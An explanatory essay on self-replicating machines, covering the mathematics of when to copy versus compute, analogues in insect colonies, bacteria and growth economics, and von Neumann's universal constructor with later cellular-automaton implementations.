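# Self-replicating machines: when copying is favoured over computing, and what it means for competition among artificial agents

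## Copying, computing and the choice between them

A self-replicating machine can build a working copy of itself from materials it finds around it. Living cells do roughly this, and so do some computer programs, which need only memory and processor time. Nobody has yet built a factory or spacecraft that can do it unaided, though engineers have drawn up plans for both. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the first general account of how such a machine could work. His account centres on a universal constructor, a machine that builds any machine in a given class from a coded description. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-20th century, von Neumann wanted his machines to perform arbitrary useful tasks as well as reproduce.

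However, useful work and reproduction compete, because both usually draw on the same limited supply of energy, time or money. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), for example, small programs use one finite supply of energy for computing, interacting and reproducing.

Suppose a machine can spend a month either doing one unit of computation or building a copy of itself. If its owner needs results at the end of that month, the copy arrives too late to help. Over two months the choice makes no difference, because one machine computing throughout does two units, while copying first leaves two machines to do one unit each in the second month. Over three months, copying first yields four units instead of three. The advantage grows quickly with more time, because the copies can also make copies.

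A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself, such as a molecule, a program, a factory or a probe. In 1962, Edward F. Moore proposed a formal test for replication by patterns in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state by the same local rule. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) restates the test as follows: a pattern surrounded by inactive cells replicates itself if, for any number N, the grid at some time holds at least N copies. The test does not specify how fast the copies must appear, but the choice between copying and computing depends on that speed. The growth rate, r, is the rate at which a population of replicators grows when all its effort goes into copying, and the doubling time is 0.693 divided by r. A replicator's payload is whatever it carries or does that it does not need for making copies, which here is computing.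 The carrying capacity, K, is the largest population that the available resources can support. Selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs when some types leave more copies than others, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Copy first, compute last

Suppose an owner starts with N₀ machines and wants as much computing as possible by a deadline T. At each moment a fraction u of the machines' effort goes into copying and the rest into computing. The number of machines, N, then grows at the rate

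dN/dt = r·u·N

and useful output accrues at the rate

w·(1 − u)·N

where w is what one machine produces per unit of time when it only computes. The owner may change u as often as she likes. Three assumptions sit underneath: each copy adds as much real capacity as the original, materials cost nothing, and machines do not decay.

The best plan depends on what one more machine is worth. With time τ left before the deadline, a machine that will only compute is worth w·τ. During a short interval dt, an existing machine can either earn w·dt by computing or build a fraction r·dt of a new machine, worth r·dt·w·τ. Copying is better when r·τ is greater than 1, which means when more than 1/r remains. With more time than that left, a machine is worth more than w·τ because it can also copy, which strengthens the case for copying. The owner therefore never gains by computing first and copying later. She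 also never gains by mixing the two, because at any given moment each activity brings a fixed return per unit of effort, and the better one should get all of it. Control theorists call this kind of plan "bang-bang".

So the machines copy until 1/r before the deadline, and then they only compute. By the switching date the population has reached N₀·e^(rT−1), and each machine computes for a further 1/r. Total output is

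(w·N₀/r)·e^(rT−1)

against w·N₀·T for computing throughout. If r·T is 1 or less, the switching date would fall at or before the start, and the owner should never copy at all. The ratio between the two totals is e^(rT−1)/(rT), so the advantage of copying depends only on how many doublings fit before the deadline.

With a doubling time of one month, r is 0.693 per month and 1/r is about 1.44 months. The comparison below shows the output for different stopping dates, starting with one such machine and a twelve-month deadline. Output is measured in machine-months, the work of one machine computing for one month.

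| Copy until month | Machines at that date | Total output (machine-months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (never copy) | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 64 | 384 |
| 9 | 512 | 1,536 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 10.56 (the optimum) | about 1,507 | about 2,174 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 12 (never compute) | 4,096 | 0 |

The best plan produces about 181 times as much as computing all year, although it yields nothing for the first seven-eighths of the year. Because all the output comes at the end, the result depends heavily on when the owner switches from copying to computing. Switching a month too early loses about 15 percent of the possible output, switching a month too late loses about 39 percent, and never switching loses all of it.

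How a machine builds its copy can matter as much as how quickly it works. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares two machines that each need one cycle of work to make a copy. If the copy does no work until it is finished, the population doubles every cycle, giving 2ⁿ machines after n cycles. If each part starts work as soon as it is finished, such as a lathe that runs while the rest of the factory is being built, the population multiplies by e, about 2.718, every cycle. After 20 cycles, the first method gives roughly a million machines and the second several hundred million. In the twelve-month example, with a cycle of one month, switching to the second method raises the best output from 2,174 machine-months to nearly 60,000.

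### Relaxing the assumptions

Materials are the easiest to add back to the model. Suppose each copy takes materials worth c, in the same units as output. A new machine then has to make up for c as well as the computing its builder gave up, so the switch to computing comes earlier, at 1/r + c/w before the deadline. If the materials for one machine cost three months of a machine's output, the owner in the example should stop copying 4.4 months before the end. Her gain, net of materials, falls to about 275 machine-months, an eighth of what it was. Copying is still far better than not copying, but the cost of materials removes most of the factor of 181, however fast the machines can build.

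Decay also favours computing. If machines fail at a rate m, a new machine may fail before the deadline, and the final computing phase lengthens to −ln(1 − m/r)/m. For example, if machines would double every month without failures but fail half as fast as they copy themselves, the final phase lasts two months instead of 1.44. If m reaches r, copying can at best replace losses, and the owner does better to compute from the first day.

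The remaining assumption, that a copy adds real capacity, is harder to relax by adjusting a formula. A second lathe cuts more metal, but a second copy of a program does not increase the total work done if it shares a processor with the first. It needs its own host, the hardware on which a copy runs. For the owner's purposes, r is therefore the rate at which the population acquires hosts, however fast the program can copy. Defective copies add nothing either. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), in which small language models copy themselves using a measured amount of compute from a fixed budget, found that fitness depended on viable descendants and not on replication speed.

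### Wasps, bees and economies

Biologists and economists had both found this pattern before anyone applied it to computing machines. In 1976 Macevicz and Oster asked how an insect colony that lives for one summer should divide its food between workers, which gather more food, and reproductives, the males and future queens that alone carry the colony's genes into the next year. Workers correspond to copies, reproductives to output, and the end of summer to the deadline. *Optimal time--energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, a thesis on the same model, concludes that the colony should raise only workers until about one generation before the season ends, then only reproductives. Colonies of two wasp species, *Polistes fuscatus* and *Vespa orientalis*, do switch suddenly in this way.

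Many other species do not switch abruptly. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007) lists wasps, bumble bees and sweat bees whose colonies shift gradually, raising workers and reproductives side by side. The usual explanation had been that colonies hedge against summers of unpredictable length. The paper tested this idea in the model and found that uncertainty moved the best switching date earlier, but the switch stayed abrupt unless the length of the season varied a great deal. For the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum* near Würzburg, the season of about 50 foraging days varies by only about five, which is too little to produce a gradual shift. The paper leaves other explanations open, including slowing colony growth and conflict between the queen and her workers.

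The earlier switch arises because all colonies in a region suffer the same bad summers. The model therefore measures success by the geometric mean over years, which a single disastrous year lowers sharply. A machine owner who cares only about average output has no such reason to switch earlier. As long as the deadline never falls before the planned switch, her output is proportional to the time between the switch and the deadline, so only the expected deadline matters.

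The thesis also shows that the sharp switch depends on constant returns, where the hundredth unit of food turns into as many offspring as the first. Under diminishing returns, a colony can do best by producing both kinds at once. The same should hold for computing. If the thousandth machine working on a problem adds much less than the tenth, there is some reason to start a few machines on it early. Still, the all-or-nothing pattern appears elsewhere in biology. The lining of the intestine grows from small pits called crypts, and *Optimality as a framework for understanding developmental robustness* reports that a crypt minimises its time to maturity by first completing its pool of stem cells and only then switching to a different pattern of division.

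Economists came to the long copying phase through growth theory. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, von Neumann (1945) described an economy in which goods are made from other goods, a theory he first presented at Princeton in 1932. Each production process turns some goods into others in fixed proportions and can run at any scale. Natural resources and labour are unlimited. People consume only the necessities of life and reinvest the rest. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a single highest rate of balanced expansion, and that the interest factor equals the expansion factor. The available technology alone determines both. If the economy's only good is the machine that doubles itself every month, both factors are 2. Money lent for a month must come back doubled, because any borrower could double it by building machines.

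Von Neumann's economy has no payload. Later economists asked how to reach a desired stock of goods by a fixed date, and their answer became known as the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll road. A driver making a long trip does best to take the turnpike even if it is off the direct route, and to leave it near the end. Paul Samuelson wrote the first paper on the subject in 1949, and *Samuelson Turnpike and Optimal Growth Theory, 1940s–1960s* traces his idea to von Neumann's article. In Keeler's formal statement (*A Twisted Turnpike*, 1970), long efficient paths of accumulation stay near the path of fastest balanced growth most of the time. The copying machines follow a simple version of this rule. They stop copying 1/r before the deadline however long the plan is, so the share of time they spend copying rises from 88 percent for a one-year plan to nearly 99 percent for a ten-year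 plan.

### No deadline

Take the deadline away and the plan runs into trouble. Let the owner discount later results at a rate ρ, so that a result that arrives after a time t counts for e^(−ρt) of the same result today. If the machines copy until some date s and compute for ever after, the whole stream of output is worth

(w·N₀/ρ)·e^((r−ρ)s)

at the start. When r is larger than ρ, this value rises without limit as s moves later. Whatever stopping date the owner picks, a later one is better, and if she always acts on that reasoning she ends up with no output at all. No best stopping time exists.

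The economist Tjalling Koopmans met the same obstacle in planning for a whole economy. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he found that with an unlimited future, there is a smallest discount rate for which an optimal path exists. That rate is r for the machines but zero in his model, because capital in his economy has diminishing returns and cannot keep multiplying at a constant rate.

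If r is smaller than the discount rate ρ, the owner should compute from the start and never copy. This condition hardly matters for fast replicators, since a machine that doubles every month has an r of about 830 percent a year, far above any ordinary discount rate. But a machine that takes twenty years to double has an r of only 3.5 percent a year. Its owner could reasonably decide either way, because a small difference in the chosen discount rate would change the answer.

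Limiting the population, most simply with a hard ceiling, restores a best plan. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) models an economy with constant returns and a maximum stock of capital. It finds that a patient enough planner puts investment ahead of consumption until capital reaches its maximum, in finite time, and then holds consumption steady. Planners above a certain threshold of impatience let capital run down, and those above a second threshold invest nothing.

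More often crowding sets in by degrees. The usual formula is the logistic one, which Diekert (2013) sets out in lecture notes on fisheries and forests; with the copying fraction added it becomes

dN/dt = r·u·N·(1 − N/K)

Growth is nearly exponential while N is small and falls to zero as N reaches K. With no deadline, a machine that computes for ever is worth w/ρ. An hour of copying in a crowded population makes only r·(1 − N/K) new machines, so copying pays as long as r·(1 − N/K)/ρ is greater than 1. The owner should therefore stop copying when

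N = K·(1 − ρ/r)

At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that is 99.4 percent of the carrying capacity for the machine that doubles every month, and half for a machine with an r of 10 percent a year.

Resource economists have a similar rule, which *Optimal Management of Renewable Resources with Growing Demand and Stock Externalities* (Berck, 1979) describes as setting the interest rate equal to the rate at which the population's growth increases. Under logistic growth, and ignoring the costs of fishing, the rule leaves a fish stock of K·(1 − ρ/r)/2, half the corresponding number of machines. The results differ because catching a fish removes it, whereas computing leaves the machine in place. For the same reason, an impatient owner may empty a fishery but would only stop copying machines. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that harvesting to extinction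 can be optimal for a small stock when the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential.

A deadline and a ceiling can apply together. Copying is then the better choice as long as r·(1 − N/K)·τ is greater than 1, where τ is again the time left. If the twelve-month example has room for only 1,000 machines, the owner should stop copying at about nine and a half months, when she has some 420. Her output is then about 1,050 machine-months, half of what it would be without the ceiling, even though she stops far short of it.

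### Why crowding in space slows growth

Freitas and Merkle list four conditions for exponential growth: abundant materials, energy and information; unrestricted waste disposal; no geometric constraint on where replicators can stand or move; and no heavy losses. The geometric constraint is the one that better machines cannot permanently remove.

If square machines on a plain each build copies on the plots next to them, a machine with neighbours on all four sides has nowhere left to build. Freitas and Merkle report a calculation by Taneja and Walsh in which such a population doubles for only four generations, after which only the machines at the edge can reproduce. The length of the edge grows as the square root of the area behind it, so the population grows quadratically. In one layout it is 2n² − 6n + 8 after n generations. This gives 16 machines at the fourth generation, the same as doubling,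 but only 688 at the twentieth, when doubling would give more than a million. Starting from several well-separated sites only delays the slowdown, because the gaps between the sites fill up.

Machines that can travel before they settle avoid this limit but face another. If nothing moves faster than a speed V, then after a time t the whole population lies within a distance V·t of its starting point, in a region whose volume grows as t³. If each unit of volume has a limited number of usable sites, the population can grow no faster than t³, even if the machines copy themselves instantly. Exponential growth at rate r and constant density would require the radius of the occupied region to increase at r/3 times its current length. This speed exceeds V once the radius passes 3V/r, so a colony can grow exponentially only until it reaches that size.

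Spatial limits change the owner's choice in two ways. First, a population that grows as t³ has a proportional growth rate of 3/t, which eventually falls below any positive discount rate, so the owner no longer postpones computing forever as in the last section. Second, a machine in the interior, where every neighbouring site is occupied, cannot copy itself, so it can compute without slowing the population's growth. The owner has to choose between copying and computing only for machines at the frontier.

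### Choosing to copy and being selected for copying

In the cases so far, an owner with a goal and a deadline has decided how the machines divide their effort between copying and computing. Selection can also shape that division, without a goal or a deadline, if machines differ in how they divide their effort and pass the difference on to their copies.

If one type spends all its effort on copying and another spends a share s of its effort on computing, the pure copiers grow at the rate r and the others at r·(1 − s). After n doublings of the pure copiers, the ratio of pure copiers to the computing type has grown by a factor of 2^(ns). With a share of 10 percent, this is a factor of 1,024 after 100 doublings. No real environment has room for 100 doublings, which would multiply the population by about 10³⁰, but the ratio can shift without population growth. In a full environment where machines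 wear out and are replaced, the pure copiers fill more of the vacancies relative to their numbers, so the ratio moves further in their favour with each round of replacement.

Computing can survive this if it pays its way in copies. Suppose that the computing raises the growth rate by a proportion g, perhaps by finding materials or by avoiding damage. The computing type then grows at r·(1 + g)·(1 − s), and it outgrows the pure copiers when

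g > s/(1 − s)

A payload that takes 10 percent of effort must raise the growth rate by more than 11 percent. One that takes half must more than double it, and one that takes 90 percent must raise it more than tenfold. The condition does not depend on what the computing is worth to anyone else.

Bacteria allow a rough check on the simple model, in which diverting a share s lowers the growth rate by a fraction s, because biologists can make a cell produce a protein that does nothing for it. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* puts the measured loss of fitness at about one to two times the useless protein's share of all the protein in the cell. The model is therefore about right, though it may underestimate the loss. The mechanism is similar too. A cell builds its proteins with ribosomes, which are themselves partly protein, and *Protein degradation sets the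 fraction of active ribosomes at vanishing growth* describes growth as set by the fraction of ribosomes that are busy making other ribosomes. The fit is imperfect because the ribosomal share of the cell rises linearly with the growth rate but is above zero even at zero growth. A common interpretation is that some ribosomes are inactive. Genes that engineers insert into bacteria face the same competition. In fast-growing cells, according to *Gene Expression Depends on the Interplay Among Growth, Resource Biogenesis, and Nutrient*, ribosomes preferentially make more ribosomes, at the expense of the engineered product.

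Selection can act on very small payloads. A typical bacterial protein makes up between 3 and 21 millionths of the cell's protein, and bacterial populations are so large that, in theory, an advantage of one part in a million should be enough for a variant to spread. Yet *Escherichia coli* carries hundreds of genes for digesting foods other than glucose, which do nothing for it while glucose is available. It probably keeps them because glucose runs out. A payload can fail the s/(1 − s) condition on most days and still meet it on average if the cell could not grow without it on the remaining days.

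Freitas and Merkle note that in an empty environment the best strategy is to put everything into reproduction and as little as possible into each offspring, which ecologists call r-selection. Near the carrying capacity, it is better to produce a few well-equipped offspring that use scarce resources efficiently, which is K-selection. A computation that helps a machine win a contested site, or do more with the same energy, has little effect on growth while sites are plentiful but may decide the outcome once they are scarce.

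An owner's plan and selection can therefore favour the same behaviour for a long time before they conflict. Both favour pure copying until 1/r before the deadline, when the owner wants every machine to stop copying and start computing, but selection still favours any machine that ignores the instruction. How much this matters depends on the number of doublings. In the final phase of the twelve-month plan, a machine that keeps copying and its descendants multiply by a factor of e, less than three, so a few such machines are only a nuisance. If every machine is an exact copy of the first and follows the same plan, selection has no differences to act on. But if machines copy with errors over hundreds of generations and without a deadline, a variant that has lost the instructions to stop and compute will outgrow the rest, because those instructions are themselves payload.

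## Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Selection can remove a machine's instructions for computing only if the machine carries instructions, copies them and passes them on. Von Neumann worked out how a machine could do this before biologists discovered how cells do it. He started from a puzzle he described in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. His colleague Arthur Burks later edited the lectures and an unfinished manuscript into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

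Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated. Machines, however, seem bound to build only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and any machine that builds another needs a complete description of it, plus rules for doing the work. A line of machines building machines should then get simpler with every generation. Von Neumann remarked that each view looks obvious as soon as one adopts it, although the two contradict each other.

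Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how much a thing can do, and admitted he had no way to measure it. He suspected that machines below a threshold number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

A machine that has to build itself faces a further difficulty. If it needs a complete description of itself, and the description is part of the machine, then the description must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann calculated how long the description would be for a machine laid out on a grid of squares. Describing a machine that fills a rectangle of a by b squares takes ab numbers for the contents of the squares and six more for the machine's size and position.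 With commas between the numbers and a full stop at the end, the description takes up at least 2ab + 12 squares. This is more than twice the size of the machine, so the description can't fit inside.

A machine might instead copy itself by inspecting itself, without needing a description. Von Neumann considered a tool that examines any object, lists its parts and their connections, and builds another. He saw two practical problems. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones have been listed. Inspecting a working machine also means sending signals into it, and a part that responds may set off others, so the machine changes during the inspection. He also thought any general method of this kind would probably run into logical paradoxes. Self-inspection may still be possible in a machine designed for it. Sipper (1998), in *Fifty Years of Research on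 Self-Replication*, describes small loops by Ibáñez and colleagues that assemble their own description as they copy themselves.

### The constructor, the copier and the description

Von Neumann's solution has three working parts and a separate description. The universal constructor, A, takes a description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X out of loose parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, turns one description into several identical ones without interpreting it. The controller, C, switches on B, then A, then attaches a description to the new machine and releases the two together. Each description is a tape, which is a line of symbols. A tape is much easier to copy than a machine because its parts come in a fixed order and do not react when something reads them.

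None of the three parts can reproduce by itself. A can build X only if it is given φ(X), B only copies tapes, and C only operates A and B. But X can be any machine that A can build, including A+B+C. With M standing for A+B+C, a full cycle runs as follows.

| Step | What exists afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Start | M with one tape φ(M) |
| C switches on B, which turns one tape into three | M and three tapes φ(M) |
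| C switches on A, which builds a machine and uses up a tape | two machines M and two tapes φ(M) |
| C attaches a tape to the new machine and releases it | M with φ(M), and another M with φ(M) |

The offspring is now in the same state its parent started in, so it and its own offspring can repeat the cycle. There is no infinite regress because φ(M) describes A, B and C but not itself. The machine uses the tape twice, as instructions to carry out and as marks to copy, and a copier of fixed size can copy a tape of any length. Von Neumann also answered the charge that the argument is circular. He had defined A and B before choosing any particular X, and C in terms that fit every X, so he could choose an X that contained all three.

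How fast the population grows depends on how many copies of the tape B makes. In the lectures, B makes only two. A uses up one and the offspring takes the other, which leaves the parent with none. Only one machine can therefore reproduce at any time, and the population grows by one per cycle instead of doubling. Burks pointed out in an editorial note that a third copy solves the problem. In the manuscript, written in 1952 and 1953, von Neumann had A read the tape without destroying it, so the parent keeps its own. He also distinguished there between machines that build one offspring and stop and machines that keep building. Only machines that keep building can double in number, and they need a rule for choosing a fresh site each time, because a machine built on top of an earlier one would destroy it.

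The same trick works in ordinary language. Freitas and Merkle give an instruction that begins "Print the following statement twice, the second time in quotes:" and then repeats those words inside quotation marks. Anyone who follows it reproduces the whole text. The unquoted words act as the machine and the quoted words as the tape.

Cells turned out to work in a similar way. Freitas and Merkle report a comparison in which ribosomes and their supporting machinery correspond to A, the enzymes that copy DNA to B, the molecules that switch genes on and off to C, and the DNA itself to φ. A cell also uses its DNA in two ways, to make proteins and to make more DNA. The match is incomplete because cells contain much that has no counterpart in the scheme.

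### A machine that also does something else

Nothing in the cycle requires the tape to describe only A, B and C. Suppose it also describes a further machine D, which can be anything that A is able to build. Then

(A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C+D) produces (A+B+C+D) + φ(A+B+C+D)

and from then on D appears in every generation. Von Neumann compared D to the enzymes that a gene causes a cell to make besides copying itself. D could equally be a computer, and this is where useful computing enters the scheme, as payload. Changing the payload means changing the tape, while the reproducing machinery stays as it was.

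The automaton must still build D and copy D's description in every generation. If copying and building take time in proportion to the length of the tape, and D accounts for a share s of that length, a cycle takes 1/(1 − s) times as long as it would without D. The growth rate falls from r to r·(1 − s), just as it does for a machine that spends a share s of its effort on computing. D slows growth by this much even if it never runs. If it does run and draws on the same energy or time as A and B, it slows growth further.

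The tape can also describe offspring that differ from the parent. Freitas and Merkle note that a constructor can build machines that can reproduce or machines that cannot. An owner with a deadline could save some work by making any machine built after the date for copying consist of D alone, since its constructor would never be used.

What happens after a random error depends on where the error falls. Von Neumann went through the cases for a change in a single element:

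- A change in A, B or C itself usually stops the machine from reproducing properly.
- A change in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile.
- A change in the part of the tape that describes D gives the offspring a different machine, D′, and an altered tape. The offspring reproduces normally and passes D′ on.

If D is damaged but its description is not, the offspring does not inherit the damage, because it is built from the description on the tape.

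So D is the part of the machine that can vary from generation to generation without stopping reproduction. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann hoped that heritable changes would let the machines take on more and more complex tasks, until they could solve hard scientific and engineering problems. But a mutation that deletes D is as heritable as one that improves it, and selection will favour the deletion unless D meets the condition g > s/(1 − s).

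Von Neumann wrote only a few lines about selection. He saw that machines reproducing in the same space would collide, thought that such conflicts might drive evolution, and left the conditions for later study. He also saw no difficulty in a machine rewriting the D section of its own tape in response to outside events. Such a machine could pass on what it had worked out during its life, giving its computing a second way to affect later generations.

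### A lake full of parts

Von Neumann described two settings in which the scheme could run. In the earlier one, which Burks called the kinematic model, the machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, pictures the parts drifting at random on the surface of a lake.

In talks to a small group of friends in June 1948, von Neumann listed eight kinds of part. Four handle signals. One passes on a signal if either of its inputs is on, one only if both are on, and one only if the first is on and the second is off. The fourth produces signals. The other four parts are a rigid girder, a device that welds parts together, a device that cuts them apart, and a muscle that contracts when it receives a signal. The tape is a zigzag chain of girders. An extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0.

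To identify a part that has drifted into it, the machine touches the part with two probes and tries to send a signal through it. Some parts transmit the signal, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts. In Freitas and Merkle's description, if the part is the wrong one, the machine throws it back and picks up another.

Von Neumann considered the choice of parts a matter of common sense. Parts as capable as whole organisms would leave no problem to solve, while single atoms would get the designer stuck in chemistry, so he chose something in between. His model does not cover where the parts come from. It also leaves out energy, though he thought he might add a battery as another kind of part later. Copying therefore uses up only time, since materials are unlimited and D can run without taking anything away from A and B.

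Von Neumann never completed the design. Freitas and Merkle cite an estimate that the machine would need hundreds of thousands or millions of parts. Burks thought movement was the obstacle. Precise rules for how parts travel, meet and join are hard to write, and they would still be too unlike real physics to teach anyone about it. They would also add little to the questions about organisation and control that interested von Neumann.

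### A grid of cells

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the lake with a cellular automaton, the kind of grid for which Moore devised his test. Time advances in ticks, and each cell's state depends on its own state and its neighbours' states at the previous tick. In von Neumann's version the grid is infinite, and each square cell has 29 possible states and four neighbours.

A machine in this world is a pattern of states. Building one means changing the states of blank cells, so the only material needed is empty space. Nothing moves in the ordinary sense, and von Neumann remarked that relocating a machine would be about as complex as reproducing it.

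The 29 states fall into five groups.

| Group | States | What the cells do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 1 | Empty space |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Wires pointing in one of four directions, with or without a pulse |
| Special transmission | 8 | The same, except that their pulses erase ordinary wires and confluent cells |
| Confluent | 4 | Junctions that fire only if every ordinary wire pointing at them delivers a pulse |
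| Sensitised | 8 | Short-lived stages between a blank cell and a finished one |

Wires and junctions can carry, combine and split signals, so an engineer can lay out logic circuits on the grid. The same pulses also build new components. A pulse that reaches a blank cell sensitises it, and the pulses and gaps over the next few ticks determine what it becomes. For instance, four pulses in a row make a confluent cell, and one pulse followed by four gaps makes a wire pointing right.

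The construction arm is a pair of wires that extends from the machine into blank space. The machine uses well-timed pulses to lengthen the arm, shorten it, or write a cell at its tip. In Pesavento's (1995) *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, the arm writes cells only while retracting to the left, which keeps it clear of what it has already built. The new machine has to stay inert during construction, because a half-finished circuit that started to react could wreck the rest. When the last cell is in place, the arm delivers a single pulse that starts the new machine.

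The constructor is therefore universal only for machines that can remain inactive until something starts them. It cannot build a pattern that is already active. Freitas and Merkle report a related caution from Barry McMullin that a universal constructor does not automatically belong to the class of machines it can build. Von Neumann ensured that his did, partly by considering only machines that begin inactive.

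The tape is a row of cells in which a wire pointing down stands for 1 and a blank cell for 0. To read a cell, Pesavento's machine sends the signal 10101 into it through a loop of wire. If the cell is a wire, the whole signal comes out at the other side. If it is blank, the first four ticks of the signal turn it into a wire, and only the last pulse gets through. The different outputs distinguish a 0 from a 1, but reading a 0 changes it into a 1, so the machine has to restore the 0 before moving to the next cell.

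The machine goes over the tape several times, first to find where the offspring's tape belongs, then to measure the tape's length, then to copy it and finally to build the offspring. During copying, the arm writes one cell of the new tape for each bit. During building, the machine reads the bits in groups of five and executes each group as an instruction. The group 11001 moves the arm right, 10101 moves it up, 10011 moves it down and 11101 releases the starting pulse. Most other groups specify a state for the arm to write. The group 11011 ends the phase, and a counter, which corresponds to C in the general scheme, rewires the machine for the next one.

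Von Neumann showed that his grid can also hold a computer able to carry out any computation. He did not need one for reproduction, and Pesavento stresses that a universal constructor can work without it. A designer can add such a computer to the machine as D, just like any other device. Alvy Ray Smith later proved, however, that universal computation alone is enough to obtain reproduction.

### What a copy costs

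Von Neumann seems to have stopped work on the manuscript in 1953, with the design incomplete, and Burks worked out how to finish it. For decades nobody could run the finished design. Sipper found estimates of its size ranging from 50,000 to 200,000 cells. Pesavento, then a high-school student in Italy, produced the first implementation in 1994 with Renato Nobili. They added three states so that signals could cross, which made the machine much smaller.

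The body of their machine has 6,329 cells, but its tape has 145,315, and one reproduction takes about 63 billion ticks. At a thousand ticks a second that would take two years, and they had not seen the machine reproduce when they published the design. Tim Hutton, who has worked on several machines of this kind, told Freitas and Merkle that he once left it running for a week. The simulation slowed from thousands of ticks a second to one every five seconds, and covered less than half the tape. In 2008 programmers extended Golly, a simulator that saves time by reusing earlier results for repeated patterns, to handle these rules, and reproduction then took only minutes. Meanwhile Nobili, William Buckley and later Goucher found ways to shorten the tape.

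| Design | States | Body (cells) | Tape (cells) | Ticks per copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pesavento and Nobili, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63.4 billion |
| Nobili, 2007 | 32 | 5,313 | 56,325 | 9.59 billion |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Buckley, 2009 | 32 | 4,855 | 23,577 | 1.63 billion |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 0.18 billion |

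In every row but the last, the time is within three percent of three times the square of the tape's length. The likely reason is that a pulse covers at most one cell per tick and, for every bit, has to travel out to the right place on the tape and return. On average this round trip is as long as the tape, so one pass over n cells takes about n² ticks. Pesavento's machine makes three full passes, to measure the tape, to copy it and to build from it.

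A payload therefore slows replication on the grid more than the simple formula suggests. If D takes up a share s of the tape, a cycle lasts 1/(1 − s)² times as long, and the growth rate falls to r·(1 − s)². A D that fills half the tape cuts the growth rate to a quarter, so to survive selection it would have to more than quadruple the rate in some other way. For the 1995 machine, which has about 23 cells of tape for each cell of its body, a D of 1,000 cells would make each copy take about a third longer. But once D is built, it can compute without slowing the constructor, because all the cells update at every tick anyway.

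The 1995 machine can also reproduce only once, because it does not return to its starting configuration. The population therefore grows by one machine at a time. Nobili's 2007 version can reproduce repeatedly.

The size of the machine and the computation it needs to reproduce depend even more on the rule that governs the cells. In 1968 the computer scientist Edgar Codd showed that 8 states are enough for universal computing and construction. But simpler cells each do less, so the machine needs far more of them. When Hutton laid out Codd's design cell by cell in 2009, with a few corrections, it came to 283 million cells. He estimated that it would take at least 1,000 years to reproduce on the computers of the day. John Devore had already brought the design down to 94,794 cells in the 1970s, about 3,000 times fewer, by slightly adjusting Codd's rule. Hutton's estimate therefore applies to one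 design under one rule, and is a poor guide to how much computation reproduction requires in general.

In a later blog post, *brains versus the exponential*, Hutton asked when to start the program. He calculated that if computers double in speed every 18 months, the best plan is to wait until 2023, when the job would take two years, and finish in 2025. The rule is the same as for copying machines. A doubling time of 18 months means an r of 0.46 a year, and waiting brings the finish forward as long as the job would take more than 1/r, or about 2.2 years. The dates assumed steady progress in hardware, and Hutton thought that a better algorithm might allow an earlier finish.

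### Copying and nothing else

These machines are large mostly because they can build things other than themselves. In 1984 Christopher Langton asked how small a machine could be if it only had to copy itself. He argued that universal construction is sufficient for self-reproduction but not necessary, and that living things probably don't have it.

His answer, as Sipper describes it, has 86 cells and runs on a grid where each cell can be in one of 8 states. It is a closed loop of wire with an arm sticking out at one corner. A string of signals circulates in the loop. Whenever a signal reaches the junction with the arm, it splits in two. One copy carries on round the loop, and the other travels to the tip of the arm, where it acts as an instruction to extend or turn the arm. As the string goes round repeatedly, the arm grows one side after another until it closes on itself, forming a new loop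 with a copy of the signals already circulating inside.

Langton kept von Neumann's double use of information, since each signal is both copied at the junction and carried out at the tip. But he dropped the general constructor, and the loop's signals specify only another loop, so there is no place for a D. Others simplified the loop further. John Byl made one of 12 cells, and James Reggia and colleagues made one of 5 that copies itself in 17 ticks. The fastest machine in the table above takes about ten million times as long, though the comparison is rough because the machines run under different rules and one tick may do more work in one world than in another. Computing is still possible for small replicators, and Sipper's review describes a class of later designs that add some computing ability to self-replicating structures.

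People have disputed whether such loops count as real self-reproduction, and the difficulty goes back to von Neumann. A growing crystal makes more of itself, but people don't usually call that reproduction in the same sense. Von Neumann proposed that self-reproduction should require inheritable mutations as well as offspring like the parent. Sipper and his colleagues similarly distinguish "replication", which gives an exact duplicate, from "reproduction", which involves variation and can lead to evolution.

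A rule associated with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin shows why this is not enough. In one version, each cell is either on or off, and is on at the next tick if an odd number of cells are on, counting itself and its four neighbours. If a single cell starts on, five are on after 2 ticks, one in the original place and the others two squares away in each direction. After 4 ticks there are again five, with the outer cells now four squares from the centre, and at 8, 16 and every later power of two the distance again equals the number of ticks. A larger pattern behaves as if each of its cells were copied this way separately, with overlaps cancelling in pairs. Once the spacing exceeds the width of the pattern, there are five complete, separate copies of it.

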